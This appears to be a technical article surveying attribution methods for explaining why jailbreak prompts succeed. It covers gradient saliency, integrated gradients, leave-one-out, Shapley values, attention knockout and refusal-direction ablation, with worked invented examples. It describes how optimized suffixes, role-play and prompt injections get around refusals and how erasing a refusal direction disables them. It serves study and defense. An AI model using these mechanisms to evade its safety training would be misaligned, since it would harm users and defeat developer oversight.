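# Using attribution to diagnose why jailbreak prompts succeed

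## What an attribution of a jailbreak measures

Developers train large language model (LLM) chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Attribution methods try to explain how a particular jailbreak worked by scoring how much each part of the input, or each component inside the model, contributed to a chosen output. The highest scores might go to one sentence of role-play, or to a handful of internal components, and a developer could then look for a fix there.

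Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, state the attacker's problem formally. The attacker starts from a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ refuses, and rewrites it as a new prompt $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}(M(P_j), P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true},$$

where the judge checks whether the answer fulfils the intent of the request. The judge sees the original request and never the jailbreak prompt, because the rewriting may have disguised the intent. Every successful jailbreak therefore comes with a natural comparison, the plain request that failed, and several attribution methods rely on it.

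### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the main attack families

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page, that competes with the user's task. The user is usually the victim of an injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The US standards institute makes roughly this distinction in NIST (2025), which classes jailbreaks among the attacks that a system's primary user carries out directly and says that indirect prompt injection requires control over an outside resource the model will read. NIST traces injections to the way LLM applications feed instructions and data to the model through the same channel. Web content, files and descriptions of software tools can all carry an injection, according to the taxonomy in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026).

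These terms are not always kept separate. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. The software developer Willison (2024) had already criticized this usage in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

The easiest jailbreak to recognize is the optimized suffix, a machine-searched, usually unreadable string that the attacker appends to a harmful request. The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps tokens in the string until the model becomes likely to begin its answer with an affirmative phrase. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such attacks token-level and contrasts them with prompt-level attacks, which people or other LLMs write in ordinary language. Prompt-level attacks are semantic jailbreaks,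 which work through their meaning, for example by framing the request as role-play. The taxonomy in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) includes impersonation, fiction and persuasion, as well as encoding tricks that obscure the wording of the request.

Other attacks are longer. A many-example prompt puts many invented exchanges before the real request, each showing an assistant that complies, so that the model continues the pattern. A multi-turn attack builds up to the request over several messages that may look harmless individually. Length matters for attribution because an investigator can delete a short suffix in a single step, whereas a many-example prompt may spread its effect over hundreds of passages that each contribute very little.

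*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) adopts an earlier explanation of why jailbreaks work, which identifies two failures of safety training. In one, the attack sets the safety objective against another objective, such as following instructions. In the other, the attack uses a kind of input, such as Base64-encoded text, that the model met in its original training but that safety training hardly covered. Both are hypotheses about whole classes of attack, and an attribution of one prompt can provide evidence for or against them.

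### From the prompt to the first output token

A transformer, the type of network behind most current LLMs, splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. From then on each token position carries a running internal state, the residual stream, through the layers of the model. Every layer adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the state at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and the two additions as

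$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and position $i$ can draw only on positions 1 to $i$. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head sets its own weights for how much a position draws on each of those positions. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

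A chat template inserts fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, such as a marker that ends the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. These tokens have no content of their own, but the model computes its first output token from the position of the last one. Anything in the prompt that influences that first output token has to reach this position through attention.

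There is good evidence that refusal forms at least partly in the template tokens after the instruction. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when these tokens are deleted. It also finds that the models' internal states group by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by the last token of the prompt they group by whether the model will refuse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the state at the hand-over token varies along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four open models, compared with more than 33 at content positions in the three models without a reasoning phase. Having so few dimensions makes the hand-over token attractive to study and perhaps also easy to disrupt.

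### The target decides what the attribution explains

An attribution method needs a number to explain. Call this target $f(x)$ for a prompt $x$. Leave-one-out attribution removes one span of text $s$, keeps everything else, and gives the span the score

$$a_s = f(x) - f(x \setminus s).$$

Gradient methods use a slope in place of the deletion, but they need an $f$ too, and researchers have chosen quite different ones.

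The probability of an affirmative opening suits optimized suffixes, because GCG searches for exactly that. For an opening of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, its logarithm is a sum over the tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Arditi and colleagues measure the opposite event. Each model begins its refusals with a few characteristic tokens, so they collect these in a set $\mathcal{R}$ and add up their probabilities at the first output position:

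$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t.$$

They then take the log-odds, $\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$, to spread out values close to 0 and 1. For Google's Gemma models, the set contains only the token "I". The measure takes little compute because it needs no generated answer, but it doesn't account for anything after the first token.

A judge's score of the full answer is closer to what people worry about. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) uses a trained classifier from the StrongREJECT benchmark that grades answers from 0 to 1, and counts grades of 0.65 and above as successes and grades up to 0.35 as failures. Using such a score as the attribution target requires generating a new answer for each deletion, and gradients do not pass easily through sampled text.

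For an agent, an LLM that can operate other software, the target can be the log-probability of a particular tool call, such as one that sends a file to an attacker's address. The sum above applies unchanged, with the tokens of the call as $y$. Success also needs a careful definition here. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) count an injection as successful only if the response visibly carries out the injected instruction. A response that quotes the injection, translates it or warns the user about it does not count, although it may repeat many of the same words.

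Real outputs can meet one of these targets and not another. Ben-Tov and colleagues report failed suffix attacks in which the answer opens with "Sure" and then declines. Arditi and colleagues show answers that give a stock refusal phrase followed by the harmful material, and others that contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) warns against treating every non-refusal as coherent harmful compliance.

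An invented example shows what this does to an attribution. A prompt has three spans: a role-play frame, the placeholder [HARMFUL REQUEST], and an order to begin the answer with "Sure". Deleting one span at a time gives these made-up results:

| Prompt | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of refusal at first token | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Without the role-play frame | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
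| Without the request | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Without the order to say "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Each of the three targets gives a different ranking of the prompt's parts, and all three rankings are correct. If the target is the word "Sure", the instruction to say it scores highest, at 0.70. If the target is refusal at the first token, the role-play frame matters most, since deleting it raises the probability of refusal by 0.21. If the target is the judge's score, the request itself scores highest, at 0.85, because without it the response cannot fulfil a harmful intent.

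The three scores in the judge's column add up to 1.70, twice the amount to be explained, because the frame and the request produce harm only together and leave-one-out gives each nearly full credit. The method gives redundant text too little credit. If the prompt contained two role-play frames and either were enough on its own, both would score zero.

### Which text, by which route, and would removal have helped

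Someone who asks why a jailbreak worked may want to know which text mattered, what internal route it acted through, or whether removing it would have stopped the attack. An answer to one of these questions can be almost useless for answering another. In the table, for example, the order to say "Sure" has a large effect on the response's opening, but a filter that deleted the order would barely weaken the attack.

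Finding the route requires experiments inside the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues left the suffix in the prompt and blocked attention from it to the chat-template tokens (attention knockout). Attacks that had succeeded now failed consistently. This identifies a path between two groups of tokens, but not which suffix tokens were responsible for the attack's success. A defender who wants to block the path in a deployed model also still has to find out what other information it carries.

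*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) also distinguishes between global and local explanations. A global explanation covers all jailbreaks, for example that they all make a request register as less harmful, while a local explanation covers one prompt. Different jailbreak strategies may act on different internal concepts, so a global explanation can hold on average and still be wrong about a particular prompt.

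Much of the evidence on internal routes is correlational. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, may separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's later computation uses it, and sometimes it clearly does not. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in 634 turns. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly described the risk but still took a non-defensive action.

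An intervention changes something and measures what follows. Ablation removes or blanks a part of the input or the computation, and activation patching replaces internal values from one run of the model with values from another. This is stronger evidence if the experiment has a control, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any behavior. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows why a control matters in its study of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Replacing the whole residual stream restored refusal 100% of the time, even when the new values came from a benign prompt. A single harm-related direction had a much smaller but real effect, restoring refusal more often than a random direction of equal size by 34 and 17 percentage points in the two models.

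### The refusal direction

The best-known intervention in this field comes from Arditi and colleagues, who worked with 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations at the chat-template positions over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. After choosing the best layer and position on separate prompts, they had one vector $r$ per model, the refusal direction. Then they erased it everywhere in the residual stream,

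$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. The models now answered most of the harmful requests they had refused before. Adding $r$ had the opposite effect, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

Arditi and colleagues presented this as proof that such a direction exists but left its meaning open. It might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* addresses this by appending a question about whether the user's prompt could cause harm. Pushing the model's internal state for a harmless prompt along a harmfulness direction changes the answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at no.

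Two papers suggest that a single direction can control refusal without being the whole mechanism behind it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find several directions that control refusal independently, as well as cones of directions in which every vector controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Many pairs were far from parallel, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts in nearly the same proportion. Erasing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several categories unrelated to safety.

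Attacks also affect these directions differently. In *HARC* (2026), the "Do Anything Now" role-play suppresses the refusal signal while the model reads the prompt but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second LLM keeps rewriting the request, lowers the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal becomes active. CodeAttack, which recasts the request as code, suppresses both. An attribution that targets the refusal direction would therefore miss much of what PAIR does. Models that reason before they answer are also harder to diagnose this way. Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning text can lead it toward or away from refusal, so its state at the end of the prompt does not determine whether it refuses.

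### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wants. It depends heavily on the test conditions. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama 2 7B and tried 159 harmful requests, the ASR was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. Xu and colleagues object to using ASR as the only measure, partly because two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defenses. A good attribution should show which weakness each attack exploits.

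Detectors need another measure. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{attack}} > s_{\text{benign}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{attack}} = s_{\text{benign}}).$$

A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The measure does not use an alarm threshold, so it does not show how many false alarms a deployed detector would raise.

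An overall AUROC can hide which attacks a detector responds to. Gupta and Tembey tested five methods on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 1,000 benign inputs and 2,000 injections, of which 800 succeeded. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention shifts away from the trusted instruction, reached an AUROC of 0.794. PIShield, a probe trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones, reached 0.793. But on the successful injections alone, Attention Tracker scored 0.949 and PIShield 0.637, while on the unsuccessful ones they scored 0.691 and 0.898. The overall scores nearly tied because of the mix of successful and unsuccessful injections in the test set, and a higher share of successful ones would have put Attention Tracker ahead.

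## Scoring prompt tokens by gradients and by deletion

The most direct way to explain a jailbreak is to score every token or span of the prompt. The score can be a saliency score, which is the gradient of the target with respect to a token's embedding, or a leave-one-out score, which is the change in the target when the token or span is deleted. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same prompt because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding, while deletion is a large change.

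### How Token Highlighter scores a prompt

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that jailbroken models often open their answers by agreeing to help. Their method looks for the prompt tokens to which that agreement is most sensitive:

1. Fix an affirmative reply $y$. Hu and colleagues use one sentence for every prompt: "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."
2. Run the model on the prompt, whose tokens have the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and compute the negative log-likelihood of the reply, $-\log P(y \mid x_{1:n})$. They call this the affirmation loss.
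3. Differentiate it with respect to each token's embedding and take the length of the resulting vector:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2.$$

4. Rank the tokens by this number and keep the top quarter as the "critical set".

The model never has to produce the reply. A forward pass gives its likelihood, and a single backward pass then gives the gradients for all the tokens at once. (Token Highlighter is also a defense, which shrinks the embeddings of the critical set before the model answers.)

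Every prompt, even a harmless one, has a top quarter of tokens. In the extended version of the paper, Hu and colleagues report that the highlighted tokens in ordinary questions and undisguised harmful requests are just words and punctuation that mark a question or command, such as "How", "Please" and the question mark. The ranking therefore compares tokens within one prompt and doesn't show whether the prompt is an attack.

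The highlights are more informative on actual jailbreaks, although the paper shows only three examples. With GCG, all the highlighted tokens were inside the optimized suffix. With TAP, in which one LLM rewrites the request and another rates the attempts, the highlighted text included role-play, storytelling and an order to begin the answer with an affirmation. Some of this is expected, since GCG optimizes its suffix for the same kind of target used to score the tokens, and an order to begin with an affirmation acts on that target directly.

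### What a gradient norm leaves out

Write $f(x)$ for the log-likelihood of the fixed reply. If the embedding of token $i$ moves by a small vector $\delta$ and nothing else changes, then

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \delta, \dots, x_n) \approx f(x) + \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot \delta.$$

A move of length $\varepsilon$ changes $f$ by at most about $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$. The norm therefore measures how quickly the reply's likelihood could change if the token moved slightly in the most sensitive direction, though there may be no real token in that direction.

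The norm has no sign, so a token that pushes the model toward agreement can get the same score as one that pushes it toward refusal. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a notebook that runs the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, includes a three-sentence role-play jailbreak as an example. The sentence containing the request scores 0.318, the sentence that sets up the role 0.208 and the remaining one 0.183. The request might score highest because it pushes the model toward refusal or because its wording pushes the model toward agreement, and the norm cannot distinguish between these explanations.

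The choice of text units also affects the ranking. In one notebook, IBM scored a prompt with an optimized suffix word by word. Out of 23 units, a fragment of the suffix ranked first, the verb that opens the request ranked ninth, and the two words that name the harm ranked last. When IBM scored the prompt by phrase, the verb ranked second, ahead of half of the suffix. The two runs also combined token gradients differently, so unit length may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

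A gradient can also miss a large effect because it is local. Suppose the target is $f(u) = 1 - \max(0, 1-u)$, which rises steadily with a token's strength $u$ until $u = 1$ and then stays flat. At $u = 2$ the gradient is zero, yet removing the token (setting $u = 0$) lowers $f$ from 1 to 0. *GrAInS* (2025) lists this saturation problem and instability among the weaknesses of plain gradients. Saturation can also shrink the gradients for a whole prompt at once. For a one-token reply with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$ times the gradient of the log-odds. If a jailbreak has made the reply 99% likely, this factor is 0.01 for every token. It doesn't change the ranking of tokens within the prompt, but it makes their scores look tiny beside those of a less successful jailbreak.

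Gradients miss interactions between tokens for a similar reason. Suppose two tokens have strengths $u$ and $v$, both equal to 1. Both tokens have a gradient of 1 whether the target is $u+v$ or $uv$, but deleting both lowers $u+v$ by 2 and $uv$ by only 1.

The fixed reply is also a problem because it is a guess about how a compliant answer would begin. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which studies attacks hidden in images, points out that a gradient of the first output token's probability contains little information when the attacker's target begins with a token the model would have produced anyway. On the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B, the UltraBreak attack had an ASR of 13.08% when the image tokens to mask were chosen by such gradients, and 7.88% when they were chosen by a gradient score based on hidden states. Token Highlighter should be less affected because it uses a complete sentence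 instead of one token.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up slopes along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method. An investigator chooses a baseline input $x'$, for text often an embedding of all zeros, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. For token $i$,

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

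In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, which is exactly what removing the token would cost. This is an instance of a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Unlike a gradient norm, each score has a sign and is in the units of the target. If the target is the log-odds of compliance, the scores add up to the difference in log-odds between the prompt and the baseline.

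Several mathematical results single out integrated gradients as the only method that meets certain requirements. One requirement is that a feature gets a nonzero score if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and their outputs differ. Plain gradients fail this requirement at $u = 2$. Another is that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline is also a free choice. Some points on the path, such as a prompt with half-sized embeddings, did not appear in training, yet their slopes count as much in the average as the others.

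*GrAInS* nevertheless found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, including SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input. It used these methods to choose tokens for steering a model's behavior, so the result might differ for jailbreaks.

### The share of influence held by a prepended instruction

Gradient scores can also be summed over a whole part of the input. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* to explain Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), a detector that doesn't use gradients itself. FJD puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt. It then divides the model's raw output scores by a constant, the temperature, to correct for overconfidence, and computes the probability of the most likely first output token. If that probability is below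 a threshold, FJD marks the prompt as a jailbreak.

The instruction affects detection. One test attack, AutoDAN, evolves fluent jailbreak prompts automatically. On Vicuna 7B, first-token confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.162 against AutoDAN, because the model was usually more confident on the jailbreaks than on benign prompts. Adding the instruction raised the AUROC to 0.786. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the AUROC from 0.874 to 0.944.

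To find out why, Chen and colleagues computed the saliency $S_{i,n}$ of each input token $i$ for each output token $n$. For an instruction of $m$ tokens, a user prompt of $q$ tokens and the first $k$ output tokens, the instruction's share of influence is

$$PC_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} S_{i,n}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m+q} S_{j,n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{m+q}{m}}.$$

On Vicuna 7B, the instruction had a larger share for benign prompts than for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak draws the model's attention away from the instruction, so the instruction raises confidence mainly on benign prompts. The gap was smaller when they averaged over the first five or ten output tokens.

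The square root in the formula only partly corrects for length. If every token had equal influence, the instruction's uncorrected share would be $m/(m+q)$ and its corrected share $\sqrt{m/(m+q)}$. An eight-token instruction would then score 0.45 in front of a 32-token question and 0.10 in front of a 792-token role-play. Role-play jailbreaks are often much longer than ordinary questions, so some of the measured gap may come from length.

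Other results in the paper complicate the explanation. On Llama 2 7B, "Let's think step by step" worked about as well against AutoDAN as the affirming instruction, with an AUROC of 0.961. Against Cipher, an attack that writes its requests in code, three of the four alternative instructions made detection slightly worse than no instruction. FJD is also weak against an attacker who knows the model and the detector. A suffix optimized against both lowered the AUROC on Vicuna 7B to 0.476, although suffixes optimized on other models transferred poorly and left it at about 0.9.

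### Dividing a judge's score among request, jailbreak and article

*JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) uses integrated gradients for a similar division. The benchmark tests whether jailbreaks can make LLMs write fake news, in 22 languages and for 34 regions. Each prompt has an original request to distort a news story, an added jailbreak text such as a role-play line, and the factual article. The attribution target is the harmfulness score an LLM judge gives the generated article.

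Kaneko and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over $K$ steps, take absolute values and normalize them:

$$\text{contribution}_i = \frac{|\text{IG}_i|}{\sum_j |\text{IG}_j|}.$$

They then keep the five highest-scoring tokens in each part of the prompt and rescale the scores so that the three parts' shares add up to 1. The table lists these shares beside each model's attack success rate (ASR) under jailbreak.

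| Model | Original request | Jailbreak text | News article | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 77.6% |
| Claude 4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 86.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 78.0% |
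| Llama3-8B | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 85.2% |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak text mainly determines whether an attack succeeds, while the original request has more to do with how harmful the resulting article is. The evidence for the first claim is weak. Most of the pattern comes from the difference between the three closed models, which have low shares for the jailbreak text and lower success rates, and the six open ones. Among the open models, Qwen3-4B has the smallest share for the jailbreak text but the highest success rate. The paper's success rates for individual attacks fit the claim better, but they are inconsistent with these averages, since all five of Llama3-70B's individual rates are above 84%.

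A more basic problem is that these scores explain why the judge rated an article as harmful, not why the attacked model wrote it. The benchmark removes refusals before judging, so the analysis includes no cases in which the model declined. An influential token in the jailbreak text may have affected the article's style or boldness without helping to get past a refusal.

It is also unclear how Kaneko and colleagues computed gradients for the jailbreak text. The judges are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, whose developers do not give outsiders access to gradients, and the method description names no substitute. The judge prompts printed in the paper have places for the factual article and the generated one, but none for the jailbreak. Without these details, the shares are hard to interpret even as an account of the judge.

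### Deleting one span at a time

Deletion avoids much of this uncertainty, because the investigator changes the real prompt and sees what the model does. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) was an early general account of the approach. It erased words, phrases and a network's internal units, and also looked for erasures that improved the model's decision. Leave-one-out scores also capture effects in both directions, since a positive score means that a span supported the output and a negative score means that it worked against the output.

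*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines the target $f$ as the log-likelihood of a response $R$ that the model has already given. A span's score, $f(x) - f(x \setminus s)$, is then how much that log-likelihood drops when we delete the span.

Keeping $R$ fixed avoids generating and grading new answers, but the score then measures only how likely the recorded answer is. If deleting a role-play line from a jailbreak makes that answer much less likely, the model may now respond safely, or it may give the same harmful help in other words. An investigator has to generate a new answer and judge it to tell which.

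Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the complete prompt and one for each deletion. To reduce this computation, Liu and colleagues reuse stored results for the text before the deleted span, which should save about half the work and gave a 1.6-fold speedup in practice. They also replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family; scores from 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models had a correlation of 0.94. Finally, they delete whole paragraphs first and score sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. Combinations of these steps were up to 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and still agreed with it better than gradient norms or attention weights did.

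All these figures come from question answering over documents, where a few passages usually contain the answer. The shortcut through paragraphs assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences. On the HotpotQA benchmark, the correlation between the two was 0.97. This assumption could fail badly for a jailbreak that makes the same appeal several times.

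### Two frames that can replace each other

Suppose that a prompt contains a request and two persuasive frames, and that either frame is nearly enough on its own. The numbers are invented:

| Frames in the prompt | Log-odds of compliance | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 5% |
| Either one alone | 1.8 | 86% |
| Both | 2.0 | 88% |

Deleting either frame from the full prompt lowers the log-odds from 2.0 to 1.8, so each frame has a leave-one-out score of 0.2. The scores add up to 0.4, but the full rise in log-odds is 5.0.

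The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every order in which someone could add the spans. For a set $N$ of $n$ spans it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is the target when the prompt contains only the spans in $S$. Here there are only two orders. The frame that comes first raises the log-odds from −3.0 to 1.8, a gain of 4.8, and the frame that comes second adds 0.2. Each frame is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets

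$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4.8 + 0.2) = 2.5.$$

The two values add up to the full rise of 5.0.

A defender can use the 0.2 to see how little deleting one frame from this prompt would achieve, since compliance falls only from 88% to 86%. An analyst can use the 2.5 to divide credit for the whole effect between two frames that contribute equally. The 4.8 is also useful because it measures the effect of adding a single frame to the bare request.

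A Shapley value can mislead someone who reads it as the effect of a deletion. Imagine two other frames that do not overlap, each adding exactly 2.5 to the log-odds. Their Shapley values would also be 2.5 each, but deleting one would bring the log-odds down to −0.5 and compliance down to 38%. To distinguish the cases, an investigator has to delete the frames together as well as separately. The interaction

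$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

is −4.6 for the overlapping frames and 0 for the independent ones. A large negative value is a warning that one frame can stand in for the other.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it would also give 2.5 to each overlapping frame if the frames affected the model symmetrically and blanking both had the same effect as deleting both. A plain gradient at the full prompt doesn't satisfy completeness, and it may be small for both frames because the target is nearly flat there.

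Redundancy is probably common in jailbreaks, since an attacker has good reason to repeat an appeal that works. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested repeated context and found that methods that score each part by its marginal effect fail when the same content appears elsewhere. The tests used question answering, but they are also relevant to repeated and templated instructions.

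*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) tests Shapley values on actual jailbreak prompts by checking whether the 20 highest-scoring words include the harmful request embedded in the prompt. One measure of success was 0.630 for GCG, 0.367 for AutoDAN and 0.192 for the "Do Anything Now" role-play, and the other two measures fell in the same order. The request is apparently harder to find inside fluent text than beside an unreadable suffix. The scores in this test measure each word's contribution to a defense's classification of the prompt as harmful, not to the attacked model's compliance.

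### What each score costs

The number of model runs differs enormously. For a prompt of 20 spans:

| Score | Model runs | Sign | Result for two interchangeable frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward and backward | No | Depends on the local slope |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward | Yes | Depends on the baseline and path |
| Leave-one-out | 21 forward | Yes | Little credit for either |
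| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 forward | Yes | Credit divided between them |

Computing exact Shapley values requires a run for every subset of the spans, so in practice researchers estimate them from a sample. Leave-one-out also takes a lot of computation on long prompts, because a longer prompt means more deletions and more text to process in each run. With spans of equal length, a prompt with ten times as many spans takes about a hundred times as much computation.

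Chen and colleagues timed Llama 2 answering a set of benign prompts. It took 394 seconds without a detector, 405 with GradSafe, a detector that adds one forward and one backward pass, and 1,568 with SmoothLLM, which generates responses to ten altered copies of each prompt. A leave-one-out run on a fixed answer takes less compute than one of SmoothLLM's runs because it generates nothing, but 20 of them would still noticeably delay a deployed system. The delay hardly matters to a developer examining one successful attack after the fact, and deletion addresses the more practical question.

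Limited access to a model can rule out a method before compute becomes a concern. Gradients require the model's weights, and the score in *AttriBoT* requires the likelihood of a response that the investigator supplies. Many commercial services provide neither. An outsider studying such a model can still delete spans, but has to generate new answers after each deletion, preferably several because sampling is random, and have a judge grade them.

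## How jailbreak text changes the model's attention

Deleting a span of text can show that the span mattered, but not how it influenced the answer. That influence has to travel through attention, and researchers have found changes in attention with optimized suffixes, role-play prompts, many-example prompts, and harmful requests rewritten as poems. But their studies measured different things, and the most common measurement, the attention weight, is easy to misread.

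### Attention weight and contribution

An attention head's weights for a given position add up to 1. A large weight looks like a sign of importance, but it is only half of what determines a token's influence. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j),$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is a vector that the head computes from the internal state there. Position $j$ contributes the product of the two. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a simple example: a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

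Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT, an early transformer, on 992 Wikipedia passages. The tokens that separate paragraphs had very large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large (rank correlation −0.69). This explains the puzzling earlier finding that changing their weights hardly affected the model's predictions.

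Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) report that modern LLMs put a lot of attention on the first token of the input even when it has no relevant meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. An attention head's weights have to add up to 1 even if nothing in the text is useful to it, and Kobayashi and colleagues interpret attention to separator tokens as a way for a head to collect almost no information. A jailbreak that draws attention away from a request may therefore be moving it to tokens that influence the output or to tokens that have almost no effect, and the attention weights alone can't distinguish the two cases.

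The length of a contribution vector doesn't reliably show how much it affects the output, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. After the first layer, the state at each position also mixes information from that token and earlier ones, so attention to a word in the request can carry information from earlier tokens.

### Blocking the suffix's route to the answer

The most thorough study of attention in jailbreaks is by Ben-Tov and colleagues, who used 1,200 suffixes optimized by GCG and 741 harmful instructions, enough for 889,200 attack prompts. They did most of their analysis on Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. Some suffixes work on only a few instructions, while others, which they call more universal, work on many that weren't used to optimize them. They wanted to know what distinguishes the more universal suffixes.

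In a suffix jailbreak, the harmful request comes first, followed by the suffix, the chat-template tokens, and the model's answer. To find out how the suffix works, Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a knockout experiment on 1,000 successful attacks. Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens nearly always made the model refuse again.

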